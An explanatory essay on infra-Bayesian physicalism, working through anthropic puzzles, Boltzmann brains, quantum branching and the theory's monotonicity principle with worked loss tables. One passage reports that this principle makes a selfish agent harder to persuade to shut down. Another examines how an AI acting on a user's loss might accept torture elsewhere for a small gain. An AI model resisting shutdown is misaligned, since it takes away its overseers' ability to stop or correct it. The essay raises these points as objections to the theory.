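*Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers* (Barlow, 2024) shows how to state the main answers to Sleeping Beauty on a probability space that obeys the standard axioms, which lets us compare them precisely. A Beauty who follows IBP never calculates the probability of heads after waking, so IBP doesn't add another answer of this kind, but we can derive what she would do. The derivations here use Kosoy and Appel's selfish loss, which they did not apply to this problem.

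At each awakening, Beauty guesses how the coin landed and then hears whether she was right. Her loss is 0 if she was right and 1 if she was wrong. The feedback is necessary because a selfish loss depends only on the agent's own actions and observations. Without it, her loss could depend on her guess, but not on whether the guess was correct. Her program must also run once more after the feedback, because otherwise the universe would never run it with the feedback as input.

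If the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes twice with the same history, makes the same guess and hears the same answer, so the two awakenings count as one. Guessing heads has a loss of 0 after heads and 1 after tails, and guessing tails has the reverse. With a fair coin, both guesses therefore have an expected loss of 1/2. With a biased coin, she guesses tails only if tails is more likely than heads. If she instead wanted as many correct guesses as possible, she would guess tails whenever its chance exceeded 1/3, because she would be right twice if the coin landed tails.

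### Painting the rooms

Now suppose that after tails Beauty wakes once in a red room and once in a blue room, in either order and with no memory of the other awakening. After heads, she wakes once, in a room whose colour the experimenters choose at random. Her policy can now give a different guess for each colour:

| Policy | Best copy's loss after heads | Best copy's loss after tails | Expected loss |
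|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in both rooms | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Tails in both rooms | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Heads in red, tails in blue | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

Swapping the two rooms' guesses in the last policy does equally well. Guessing differently in the two rooms works best because, after tails, one of the two copies is sure to be right, and under the best-copy rule one is enough. Once the blue-room copy guesses tails, the red-room guess can no longer affect the loss after tails. It matters only after heads, so the best guess in the red room is heads. A thirder who woke in the red room would instead think tails twice as likely as heads.

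In 1,000 experiments with a fair coin, the mixed policy produces at least one correct guess in about 750, while either constant guess does so in about 500. The mixed policy also produces about 750 wrong guesses, compared with about 500 for always guessing tails. If every wrong guess brought an electric shock, the best-copy Beauty would still choose the mixed policy, even though it would give her copies about 250 more shocks in total than always guessing tails and would shock her red-room copy every time the coin landed tails.

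Telling her the day makes this worse. Suppose all the rooms look alike, but she learns on waking whether it is Monday or Tuesday. On Tuesday she knows that the coin landed tails, so she correctly guesses tails. The loss after tails is then 0 whatever she says on Monday, so she should say heads on Monday in case the coin landed heads. Her expected loss is 0. She would do the same if the coin had a 99 per cent chance of landing tails, even if the experimenters were going to toss it on Monday night, and her Monday guesses would then be wrong 99 times out of 100.

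Beauty makes no mistake by the standard of her own loss, and she isn't wrong about the coin. But few people who expected to wake up in that experiment would call her choice selfish in the ordinary sense, since the Monday copy gains nothing from Tuesday's success. This is a serious objection to using the best-copy rule when copies diverge, but not to the bridge transform. Kosoy and Appel never claimed that their selfish loss was the only possible one.

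Refusing to count identical copies separately can also make Beauty's guess depend on irrelevant details. Suppose she adds up her wrong guesses but counts each distinct history once, a kind of loss that fits the newer version of the theory better than the original. In the painted rooms, her expected total is 1 for always guessing heads, 3/4 for the mixed policy and 1/2 for always guessing tails, so she guesses tails. If all the rooms are identical, she is indifferent. The paint therefore affects her choice, although it gives her no information that would matter to a planner who counted both awakenings. FNC is just as sensitive to irrelevant details if the awakenings are otherwise exactly alike. Averaging over distinct histories avoids this problem in this example, since all the policies then tie with or without paint.

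### The presumptuous philosopher again

SIA makes the presumptuous philosopher a trillion times more confident in T₂ than in T₁, because T₂ predicts 10³⁶ observers and T₁ predicts 10²⁴. Suppose first that all the observers are identical copies of him. The universe runs his program on his history under both theories, so if his choice matters equally under each, the theories influence his choice equally. He therefore has no reason to call off the physicists' experiment. If all the copies receive a result that is a million times more probable under T₁, then T₁ has a million times as much influence as T₂ on what he does next.

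Most observers, though, are other people. They are not runs of his program, and they help T₂ only by giving the universe more chances to produce him. Let ε be the chance that any one observer is a run of the philosopher with exactly his history, under the same assumptions as in the comparison with FNC:

| ε | Chance that he exists under T₁ | Chance that he exists under T₂ | Influence of T₂ relative to T₁ |
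|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰ | almost 1 | almost 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | almost 1 | 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10¹² |

So IBP doesn't always stop him from being presumptuous. If his existence would be an extraordinary accident in either universe, he acts as if T₂ were a trillion times more likely, just as he would under SIA. But under IBP, as under FNC, T₂'s advantage can't exceed one divided by the chance that he exists under T₁.

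The verdict changes again if the copies diverge. Suppose both universes run the philosopher's program on very many different histories, about half of them in red rooms, and every copy must bet on one of the theories and later learns whether it won. If all the copies bet the same way, the expected loss is 1/2. If the copies in red rooms bet on T₁ and the others bet on T₂, some copies win in either universe, so the best-copy loss is 0 and the philosopher can ignore the physicists, because he no longer cares which theory is true.

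He might even favour small universes. If his copies make their observations independently, with the same chances as in the robot arm example, T₁ and T₂ both predict so many copies that almost nothing is at stake under either. A third theory on which he has only one copy would then determine his action, even if its prior were one in a billion.

A related way of reasoning, used in the Doomsday argument, lowers a theory's probability in proportion to the number of distinguishable observers it predicts. The astronomer Brian Lacki argues that this leads to solipsism, the belief that one is the only being in the world. His objection partly applies to the best-copy philosopher, who acts as if he had few diverging copies. It doesn't apply to the philosopher's beliefs, since he still puts the odds against the third theory at a billion to one. Nor does he act as if he were alone, because other people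 run other programs, and there can be as many of them under the third theory as under the other two.

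## Can a theory on which every observation occurs still guide action?

The presumptuous philosopher compares two finite universes. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) explains why an infinite universe poses a more serious problem. A black hole slowly evaporates by emitting random particles, which have a minute chance of forming a boot, a computer or a human brain in any given state. Colliding gas molecules could do the same. If there are infinitely many black holes, even the least likely brain will almost certainly appear somewhere, so every observation that a human could make is made by somebody.

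Suppose theory T₁ predicts that the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, and T₂ predicts 3.1. Astronomers measure 2.7. But in an infinite universe, some brain remembers measuring 2.7 even if T₂ is true, so "somebody remembers measuring 2.7" has a probability of almost 1 under both theories. Evidence supports a theory only if it is more probable when the theory is true than when it is false, so this evidence supports neither theory, and by the same argument no experiment could support one theory over another.

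Assuming that our observations are accurate doesn't help, because chance also produces real telescopes in unusual places where the radiation really is at 2.7 kelvin, and their users read them correctly. Bostrom allows that very large structures, such as clusters of galaxies, may be too big to form in this way, but then only a small part of science would escape the problem.

### Counting observers or comparing their shares

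FNC, which updates on the fact that somebody has your exact memories, breaks down here. Suppose that each observer has a chance of 10⁻³⁰ of having your memories, including the reading of 2.7, if T₁ is true. If T₂ is true, the chance is only 10⁻⁴⁰, because the reading would have to be a fluke. FNC's formula, 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, then gives these probabilities that somebody has your memories:

| Observers (N) | Probability under T₁ | Probability under T₂ | Odds for T₁, FNC | Odds for T₁, SSA |
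|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| 10³⁰ | 0.63 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
| 10³⁵ | almost 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁴⁰ | almost 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁴⁵ | almost 1 | almost 1 | 1 | 10¹⁰ |

Neal points out that a milder form of the problem arises without black holes. Experiments go wrong for ordinary reasons, so in a large universe somebody has a misleading reading of almost any quantity. FNC still works in this case, as the first row shows, because your full memories are much rarer than a misleading reading. For the extreme form, he recommends considering only universes small enough that your exact memories are unlikely to occur twice, and warns that thought experiments pushed to extremes have produced false paradoxes before. Tomasik finds this unconvincing. He adds that FNC assigns more probability to enormous universes, because they make your existence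 more probable. FNC therefore raises the probability of the same theories that it cannot tell apart.

SSA avoids the problem by comparing shares of observers. Bostrom changes the evidence from "somebody measures 2.7" to "we measure 2.7". Under SSA, the probability of this evidence is the fraction of observers who make such a measurement, which is far larger under T₁. Brains from black holes still exist, but ordinary observers outnumber them by trillions upon trillions to one. SSA also explains when to distrust our senses. A patient in a detox ward who feels insects under his skin should doubt that they are real, because most people in his situation are hallucinating.

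SSA works only if these fractions exist. Bostrom assumes for simplicity that the number of observers is finite, though very large. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, drops that assumption and imagines lakes that each contain infinitely many small fish and infinitely many large ones. You can't tell which lake you are at by catching a large fish, because you can't calculate the chance of catching one by dividing one infinite number by another. Likewise, an infinite universe contains infinitely many ordinary people with your experiences and infinitely many flukes.

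### Boltzmann brains

Some cosmological theories also reverse the proportions that SSA relies on. Small random fluctuations are much more common than large ones, so a lone brain forms by chance far more often than a whole planet with people on it. Ordinary life depends on stars, which burn out, whereas fluctuations can continue for as long as the universe lasts. In a universe that lasts long enough, brains formed by chance may outnumber evolved ones. Physicists call these chance-formed brains Boltzmann brains, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested that our part of the universe might be a fluctuation.

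Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, imagines a theory that predicts 10¹⁰⁰ times as many Boltzmann brains as ordinary brains. Many of the Boltzmann brains would have detailed false memories, such as having lived on Earth for 30 years. If you go by the number of brains, you should expect to be a Boltzmann brain, and therefore to disintegrate at once or see hot radiation in place of the night sky. Neither happens, so one might conclude that the theory is false.

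That conclusion is too quick, because your memory of surviving the last minute could be part of the fluctuation. According to Müller, the physicist Sean Carroll therefore argues instead that if a theory gives us reason to think we are Boltzmann brains, it undermines our reasons for trusting it, since the telescopes and textbooks that led us to it probably never existed. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable. His argument shows that nobody could have good grounds for believing the theory while also believing that they are a typical observer in it. It doesn't rule out a universe full of Boltzmann brains, and it doesn't work against someone who accepts the theory but denies that numbers determine what to expect.

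Müller denies this, arguing that physics can estimate how many ordinary brains and Boltzmann brains there are, but not how likely you are to be one or the other. That requires a further principle, such as Adam Elga's rule that you should consider yourself equally likely to be any of the observers who share your experiences. Müller's own theory, algorithmic idealism, replaces that principle. On this theory, you are an abstract pattern of information, called a self state. Both the ordinary brain and the Boltzmann brain contain it, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two you are. The probabilities of your next experiences are those that a universal method of induction, such as Solomonoff's, would assign given your self state.

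Suppose it takes 20 bits to compute "the room stays as it was" from your self state, and 60 bits to compute "everything dissolves into radiation". With these invented numbers, the first continuation is 2⁴⁰ times as likely as the second. The calculation doesn't use the number of Boltzmann brains, so you should never bet on being one, however many there are. Someone watching from outside would still see nearly all the brains with your self state dissolve. Müller replies that what happens to those brains stops matching what happens to you, and he calls such a brain a "probabilistic changeling".

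This is hard to accept, and nobody can test it from outside, because any survivor would report an ordinary day whichever theory was true. Müller also gives up the assumption that an agent is fundamentally part of an external world. But his advice about betting has a simpler defence. A Boltzmann brain that lasts for a second can't collect its winnings, so you gain nothing by betting that you are one.

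### Does suppression remove true theories too?

That defence considers only what is at stake, as IBP does. IBP also excludes many Boltzmann brains from the start. A brain that appears for an instant with a thought already complete would have been just as likely to appear if the agent's program produced some other thought, so by IBP's definition it doesn't run the program. To count, a Boltzmann brain must last long enough to work out its next action, and if it has false memories, its earlier steps must also have been run somewhere. But in an infinite universe, some brains last long enough and other brains run the earlier steps, so every history still occurs.

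Kosoy and Appel did not work through this case, but their selfish loss, which depends only on the best-off copy, gives a clear answer. Suppose an agent reads the background temperature from a telescope, adjusts a detector to suit 2.7 or 3.1 kelvin, and observes whether it works. The loss is 0 if it works and 1 if not. The two small universes each contain one copy of the agent, and the telescope is right 99 per cent of the time. In the two large ones every history occurs, so some copy always sees a working detector and the loss is 0.

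| Hypothesis | Prior | Trust the telescope | Always set to 2.7 | Do the opposite of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 2.7 K | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large, 3.1 K | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small, 2.7 K | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Small, 3.1 K | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Total loss | | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.099 |

The agent trusts its telescope, even though it assigns a prior probability of 90 per cent to universes in which no reading is evidence of anything. It can therefore keep learning from experiments without comparing shares of observers, a comparison that SSA cannot make in an infinite universe.

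But the large universe may be the real one, and suppression doesn't depend on whether a hypothesis is true. How much this matters depends on whether the agent's prior also contains a small universe with the same local laws. Suppose that a medicine works 90 per cent of the time in the true, large universe. The small universe with the same laws has a prior of one in a billion, while a rival small universe, in which the medicine works 10 per cent of the time, has a prior of one in a million. Each success multiplies the odds of the small universe with the true laws against its rival by 9, so four successes in a row multiply them by 6,561, more than the 1,000 needed to overtake the rival. If the choice matters equally under both, the agent now takes the medicine. This is the right choice, but the agent makes it because of the small universe, which doesn't exist.

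The small counterpart may be much less probable than this. If the true laws imply an infinite universe, the counterpart needs an extra rule that cuts the universe off, and each bit of that rule halves its weight. More evidence can make up for the lost weight, but no amount of evidence will make a selfish agent of this kind take an action that is worthwhile only because the universe is large. Suppression therefore removes true theories along with useless ones, though this usually does little harm when the agent only needs to know how nearby things behave.

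### Building a quantum hypothesis

Quantum mechanics is a more concrete test, because on the many-worlds interpretation every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. Physicists represent the state of a system as an arrow of length 1 in an abstract space. By the Born rule, the probability of a result is the squared length of the part of the arrow that lies in the directions belonging to that result. On the Copenhagen interpretation, the state then collapses to fit the result, so only one result occurs. The many-worlds interpretation has no collapse, and critics ask why an observer should expect the Born probabilities if some copy sees each result. If IBP implied that the universe fully runs every branch, a selfish agent would have nothing at stake in any quantum gamble.

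*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in 2024, studies a toy universe that contains a quantum environment and one agent, which consists of a policy and a memory tape. At each step the agent makes an observation, acts on it and records both, and nothing ever collapses. The hypothesis about this universe has three ingredients:

1. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy.
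2. For each policy, the Born rule gives the probabilities of every measurement that anyone could make on the agent and its environment together.
3. The hypothesis does not say how the results of different measurements go together.

The last ingredient reflects a gap in quantum mechanics, which gives no joint probabilities for measurements that nobody can make together, such as exact position and exact momentum. If two such measurements each have an even chance of "yes", their results might always match, never match or be unrelated. The hypothesis contains a distribution for each of these cases and for everything in between. A physical state is then a complete list of results, one for every possible measurement.

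The bridge transform then shows which copies of the agent exist. Suppose the agent observes a fair quantum coin and then raises its left or right hand. We can test whether the universe runs a copy that sees tails by comparing two policies that differ only in what the agent does after tails. Reading the memory tape would reveal the difference half the time. If that were the only possible measurement, the probability that no copy sees tails could be as high as 0.5, as on the Copenhagen interpretation. But other measurements treat the agent and the coin as a single quantum system, and under the best of them the two policies' outcome distributions have a total variation distance of about 0.87. The probability that no copy sees tails is therefore at most 0.13. The same bound holds for heads, so both copies exist with probability at least 0.73.

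### Which claims proved false

This example refutes the natural conjectures that IBP agrees exactly with the Copenhagen interpretation on the probability that a history doesn't occur, and that the universe runs only one copy of the agent. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics* suggests that both might become true as the number of possible actions grows, but does not prove it.

A weaker result holds for any set of histories with Born probability p. Two policies that differ only on these histories lead to quantum states whose overlap is 1 − p, and no measurement can separate such states by a distance greater than √(p(2 − p)). So some distribution in the agent's set gives a probability of at least 1 − √(p(2 − p)) that no copy has any of these histories. Reading the memory tape shows that no distribution in the set gives this a probability above 1 − p.

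| Born probability | Copenhagen: chance that the agent doesn't see it | IBP: highest chance that no copy sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.986 to 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.56 to 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 to 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.005 to 0.1 |

The two interpretations nearly agree about events that are almost certain or almost impossible, which are the events science mostly relies on. In 1,000 tosses of a fair quantum coin, the Born probability that the share of heads falls outside 40 to 60 per cent is less than one in a billion. The highest probability that no copy sees such a result is then above 0.9999. So an agent that plans for the worst case can expect its copies to see ordinary statistics.

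Two further conjectures, about losses, also failed. If heads has a loss of 0 and tails a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.5 on the Copenhagen interpretation and 0.13 in IBP, because the selfish loss is 0 whenever some copy sees heads. The difference does not always fade with time. If the first toss determines what the agent observes for the next 1,000 steps, and each step of tails adds a loss of 1, the expected total is 500 on the Copenhagen interpretation and about 134 in IBP.

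If the agent can always get from any state to any other, its lowest achievable average loss per step approaches the same value on both interpretations. In the long run, a policy that is optimal on one is therefore nearly optimal on the other. When the first observation is irreversible, IBP remains more optimistic than the other interpretation because it gives more weight to branches with low losses.

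### How this differs from ordinary many-worlds

In the standard many-worlds picture every branch exists, whereas in IBP several can exist at once but an improbable one may well be absent. Sets of branches have definite upper probabilities of being absent, which is enough for a quantum hypothesis to keep its influence on the choice of policy. In the robot arm example, suppose the good observation has Born probability 0.9 after moving left and 0.1 after moving right. If every branch existed, both losses would be 0. In IBP, by the table above, the loss is at most 0.1 after moving left and at least 0.56 after moving right, so the stake is at least 0.46.

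Unlike branching, a large amount of space still lowers the stake. If 50 distant laboratories ran the agent and made independent quantum observations, the stake would fall to at most about 0.005, as it did for 50 ordinary copies. So under IBP, a selfish agent can use quantum mechanics to guide its actions, but not a theory on which an infinite universe repeats the same quantum experiment everywhere.

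Whether such a theory can guide action depends partly on how it treats amplitudes, whose squares give the Born probabilities. In a comment on *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics*, a reader asked whether any precise interpretation could have an infra-Bayesian version. The reply describes an agent with Knightian uncertainty about which of the many worlds is real, which would judge each policy by its worst world, however small that world's amplitude. Using the Born rule for each measurement avoids this.

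One odd consequence is that branches can seem to disappear. The highest probability that no copy has a given history so far can be lower than the highest probability that no copy has any complete continuation of that history. An agent may therefore be more confident that some copy reaches a certain point than that any copy continues past it.

IBP also gives definite advice where the Copenhagen interpretation leads to conflicting predictions. In a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner, a friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory, and Wigner then measures the laboratory as a whole. If the friend acts the same way whatever she sees, quantum mechanics without collapse can predict one of Wigner's results with certainty. A friend who believes that her own measurement collapsed the state would give that result a probability of one half. If her loss depends on what Wigner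 sees, the best policy can differ between the two views, and IBP selects the one that is best without collapse.

The toy universe leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because it separates the agent from its environment at the start and writes the agent's policy into the laws of motion. A realistic hypothesis would describe particles and fields without mentioning the agent, and would have to show how something that runs the agent's program arises from them. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics* calls this missing explanation a "theory of origin", and nobody has yet made it precise.

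## Why can an extra copy never make things worse in this theory?

In the original version of IBP, every loss must obey the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never increase the loss. So under every hypothesis, including a quantum universe, the worst case for an IBP agent is that the universe runs as few computations as possible. Kosoy told Filan that the principle is the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework. It follows from how the bridge transform treats programs that may or may not be running, and she and Appel did not begin with the view that existence is always good.

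### Why the agent can't rule out that a program runs

People can describe the same universe in terms of tennis balls, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields. Suppose a hypothesis says only that a computer is switched on, which is true whatever a certain program outputs. On this description, the universe doesn't run the program. A finer description also covers the electric charges in the computer's memory. If one of these charges records the program's output, then the universe does run the program on the finer description.

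Kosoy and Appel wanted such discoveries to narrow the agent's uncertainty without overturning its earlier conclusions. If the agent had concluded from the coarse description that the program doesn't run, the finer one would contradict that conclusion. So the agent can conclude only that the program may not be running. This applies at every level, because there might always be a finer description. Kosoy told Filan that even quantum fields might be a rough summary of something smaller that encodes a great many suffering people.

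The corresponding property of the bridge transform is called downward closure. In the transform's triples (y, α, x), α is the set of possible program outputs that the physical state leaves open, so a smaller α means the state determines more about what programs output. If the transform allows a contribution that puts some weight on (y, α, x), it also allows one that moves this weight to (y, α′, x), where α′ is any subset of α that still contains the correct outputs, y.

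The proof uses the transform's second condition, which requires the hypothesis to contain what remains after we change the outputs and delete every triple whose new outputs are not in α. Using the smaller set α′ deletes at least as much, so what remains is nowhere larger than before. A hypothesis contains every contribution that is smaller than one of its members, so the new contribution also meets the condition.

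If α′ contains only y, the physical state determines the output of every program on the list. Every hypothesis therefore allows for a universe that runs all of them. But a hypothesis can rule out a universe that does not run a particular program.

### What such an agent can want

Suppose a program simulates someone in pain, and the agent's loss is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's hypothesis allows that the program is running whatever the agent does, so the worst-case loss is 1 under every policy. Now suppose the program simulates someone enjoying a meal, and the loss is 0 if it runs and 1 if it doesn't. The worst-case loss is then 1 unless the agent makes sure the program runs. The agent therefore has a reason to run the pleasant program but no reason to prevent the painful one.

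Kosoy illustrated the principle with an agent that has no memory and can only ever see a red room or a green room. Ignoring cases where the physical state connects the two programs without settling either, there are four possibilities: the universe runs the agent in neither room, in the red one only, in the green one only, or in both. The principle requires that

L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both).

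"Neither" must be the worst case and "both" the best, though ties are possible. The agent may prefer either colour to the other. With invented numbers, four ways of assigning losses compare as follows:

| Loss | Neither | Red only | Green only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best copy | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sum of gains | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average of the copies | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Red room worse than nothing | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

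The first two losses obey the principle. In the second, seeing the red room lowers the loss by 0.2 and seeing the green room lowers it by 0.7. The principle therefore does not by itself require the agent to care only about its best-off copy. Averaging breaks the principle because adding a copy in the red room raises the loss from 0.3 to 0.55. The last loss breaks it in the same way, and also because being run only in the red room is worse than not being run at all.

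An agent could be given one of the forbidden losses, but it would not act on it as written. Kosoy and Appel prove that the worst-case rule replaces the loss of each case with the highest loss in that case or in any case where the universe settles more about programs:

| Effective loss | Neither | Red only | Green only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the copies | 1 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
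| Red room worse than nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The averaging agent treats "green only" as no better than "both", because a copy may always be running in the red room too. The agent that dislikes the red room no longer has a reason to avoid being run there, because "neither" is now as bad as "red only".

### Death, copies and empty worlds

So death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and an additional copy of it can never hurt. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes a selfish agent harder to persuade to shut down. For an agent that cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters to it. Creating another world with no connection to this one can never be bad, whatever happens there.

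These comparisons assume that everything else stays the same. If making a copy used up food that the original needed, some computations would start and others would stop, and the principle couldn't rank the outcomes. It also compares only cases in which programs, including the agent's own, have the same outputs. For example, suppose a selfish agent's loss is 0.4 if it ever lies, plus half the fraction of its three days that are bad. If it tells the truth and someone kills it at once, its loss is 0.5, the same as for the worst life that could have followed. If it lies and then has one bad day out of three, its loss is about 0.57. So the agent prefers telling the truth and dying to lying and surviving, even though nothing worse than dying can happen after it tells the truth.

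### Worlds that are worse than nothing

Most people would prefer some things not to exist, such as a life too painful to be worth living or a world so cruel that nothing at all would be better. Kosoy and Appel accept that these preferences seem coherent, and call the monotonicity principle the most objectionable feature of their theory. They suggest four ways to respond, in rough order of plausibility.

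The explanation they find most plausible is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors didn't need to be, and humanity took many centuries to stop regarding the human mind as a privileged part of nature. Describing people might then require a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, which could include a rule for which of several copies "I" will experience being. A reader of the original work offered a similar explanation based on evolution, which the reader called hand-wavy. An animal in intense suffering usually had almost no chance of reproducing, so we evolved an extremely strong urge to avoid such suffering, which in some cases outweighs the urge to live. Even if this is right, it explains where the preference came from without showing that it is a mistake, and a theory of how people should choose can't leave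 out something they care about.

Alternatively, the mathematics may be flawed. Kosoy and Appel mention a simple fix, keeping only the members of the transform that leave as much open as possible. They rejected it because finer descriptions could then contradict earlier conclusions, which they expected to interfere with learning.

They also suggest that people who seem to prefer death may simply not be sure that it is the end. An agent has never died before, so it can't have learned from experience what follows. Suppose it gives a 30 per cent chance to an afterlife with a loss of 0, and otherwise expects a loss of 1. Death then has an expected loss of 0.7, and the agent will choose it over a life with a loss of 0.8. This makes the preference compatible with the principle, but it describes most people who have the preference poorly. Someone who would choose a painless death over years of torture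 usually wouldn't change her mind if she became convinced that there was no afterlife.

The last response is to accept that we should want more computations to run, even painful ones. About a year later, in a review of her work with Appel, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. She still considered IBP her best guess at how an agent should reason as part of the universe.

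### Hidden torture and hidden ice cream

In April 2023, a critic traced the problem to an asymmetry in the worst-case rule. Someone who thinks the universe is large may suspect it already contains both torture and people eating ice cream. An ordinary Bayesian has no reason to expect more of one than the other, and still avoids causing torture. An infra-Bayesian agent, assuming the worst, acts as if quarks were full of torture and contained no ice cream.

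For example, suppose the loss starts at 0.05, rises by 0.9 if a certain torture happens anywhere, and falls by 0.05 if somebody eats a certain ice cream anywhere. The agent can accept or refuse a deal that causes both.

| | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, each already happens elsewhere with probability ½ | 0.475 | 0.90 |
| Worst case in the original theory | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The Bayesian agent refuses, but the IBP agent accepts the torture to get the ice cream, because the worst case it considers already includes the torture but not the ice cream.

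The example works only if repeated runs add nothing to the loss. If each run of the torture added to the loss, preventing one would help by the same amount however many others there were. The critic therefore thinks that counting every copy in full would solve the problem, but IBP would then have to be rebuilt, because it relies on the assumption that a second run of the same program adds nothing. Full counting would also bring back Kosoy's problem of saying how many copies there are. And if the worst case included infinitely many hidden tortures, preventing one would leave the total unchanged.

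### How much harm would the principle do in practice?

Kosoy and Appel consider an AI that has learned its user's loss function and acts on it under the monotonicity principle. In their toy model, the world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The user's loss depends on the grid's whole history and can rank complete histories in any order. The history of a peaceful society is a different computation from that of a violent one, so the AI can try to bring about the peaceful history instead. The principle doesn't require it to favor violence just because violence would be an additional computation.

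They identify two situations in which the AI might choose wrongly. In the first, the AI must choose between destroying everything and a future that is even worse, and it would never choose destruction. They reply that if only these options remain, something must already have gone terribly wrong. In the second, the AI must decide whether to create several unconnected worlds, some good and some bad, and it would ignore the bad ones. It would usually have no reason to create them, but it might if it were seeking a compromise between several users. It could give each user their own world, and Alice's might contain what Bob considers atrocities.

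Kosoy and Appel conclude that the principle may not cause serious problems in practice, but warn that they may have missed other ways it could fail. The ice cream example suggests one such way. An AI can choose badly even when its situation isn't desperate if its loss refers to separate experiences instead of to one history of a whole society.

### Giving up the principle

Kosoy later worked out the mathematics of a version without the principle, which Marcus Ogren presents in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. It begins by defining a "computationalist hypothesis", a set of contributions over pairs (y, α) with no physical states. As before, the set contains every mixture of its members and every smaller contribution. It must also meet two conditions:

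1. It gives weight to a pair only if y is a member of α.
2. If we change the outputs in any of its members by any function s, and delete the pairs whose new outputs are not in α, the result is also in the set.

Under the second condition, a hypothesis can't express confidence in a program's output unless the universe runs the program. Suppose there are three computational universes, numbered 1 to 3. If the set allows universe 1 to be correct while the physical state leaves all three open, it must also allow 2 or 3 to be correct while all three are open. The set can still allow only universe 1 to be correct if the physical state rules out 2 and 3. Neither condition requires a smaller α to be possible whenever a larger one is. A hypothesis can therefore specify that the physical state leaves all three universes open, which means that no program that distinguishes them is running.

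The conservative bridge transform produces hypotheses of this kind. It starts with the original transform's maximal members, in which no weight can move to a larger α. It then adds everything that condition 2 requires, and finally all mixtures, limits and smaller contributions.

The effect is easiest to see in the earlier lamp example. Suppose the agent can also disconnect the lamp, so that it no longer depends on the program's output:

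| | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance that the program runs, lamp connected | 1 | 0.6 |
| Highest chance that the program runs, lamp disconnected | 1 | 0 |
| Highest chance that it doesn't run, lamp connected | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Highest chance that it doesn't run, lamp disconnected | 1 | 1 |

An agent that wants the program not to run has a reason to disconnect the lamp under the conservative transform but not under the original one. If the agent wants the program to run, both transforms give the same worst cases. The same holds for any loss that obeys the monotonicity principle, because its worst case is always a maximal member, and both transforms contain all the maximal members.

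The conservative agent also refuses the torture deal if its hypothesis gives no sign of hidden torture, since refusing has a loss of 0.05 and accepting 0.90. It may consider a separate hypothesis on which the quarks do contain this torture, but that hypothesis gets an ordinary prior weight. With a weight of 0.01, it would favour accepting by only 0.0005.

### What the new version keeps and what it loses

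Applying the conservative transform to a computationalist hypothesis, with α itself as the physical state, returns the same hypothesis. The transform can therefore produce every computationalist hypothesis, including those that rule out certain programs. Mixtures and intersections of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist hypotheses. Suppose one program runs if and only if a second program, which outputs 0 or 1, outputs 0. The universe must then run the second program too, since otherwise nothing physical could depend on its output. Ogren counts these properties as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

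In exchange, the new version loses the guarantee that learning more only narrows the possibilities. Kosoy and Appel had rejected a very similar repair because they expected it to interfere with learning. Neither version has regret bounds, so nobody yet knows whether Kosoy and Appel were right or how much losing the guarantee matters.

Learning may also become harder for a second reason. An agent that can object to a painful computation has to be careful about its own reasoning, because simulating a suffering person in detail would be such a computation. Ogren uses the existing term "mindcrime" for this kind of harm. The agent can often avoid it by using rough rules. For example, it can work out that somebody would dislike being caught in a thunderstorm without computing exactly how every neuron would respond. But an agent that is too afraid of running the wrong program might not run enough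 programs to learn what it needs. Ogren suggests it may have to tolerate some of these computations, perhaps only on a single trusted computer.

### Do hypotheses with many copies still lose their influence?

The newer version allows selfish losses that don't follow the best-off copy. But if a hypothesis predicts that every sequence of observations occurs under every policy, any loss that depends only on which observations occur still has a stake of 0, whether the agent cares about its best-off copy, its worst-off copy or an average.

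A large but limited number of copies is different. Take again the 50 copies that move their robot arms in the same way and then observe independently, with the original chances of 0.9 and 0.1. No loss in IBP can count identical copies separately, but in the newer version an average can count them separately if each also sees the number of its own room:

| Loss | One copy | 50 copies, no numbers | 50 copies, numbered rooms | Every observation in every room |
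|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best copy | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Worst copy | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Average over distinct histories | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0 |

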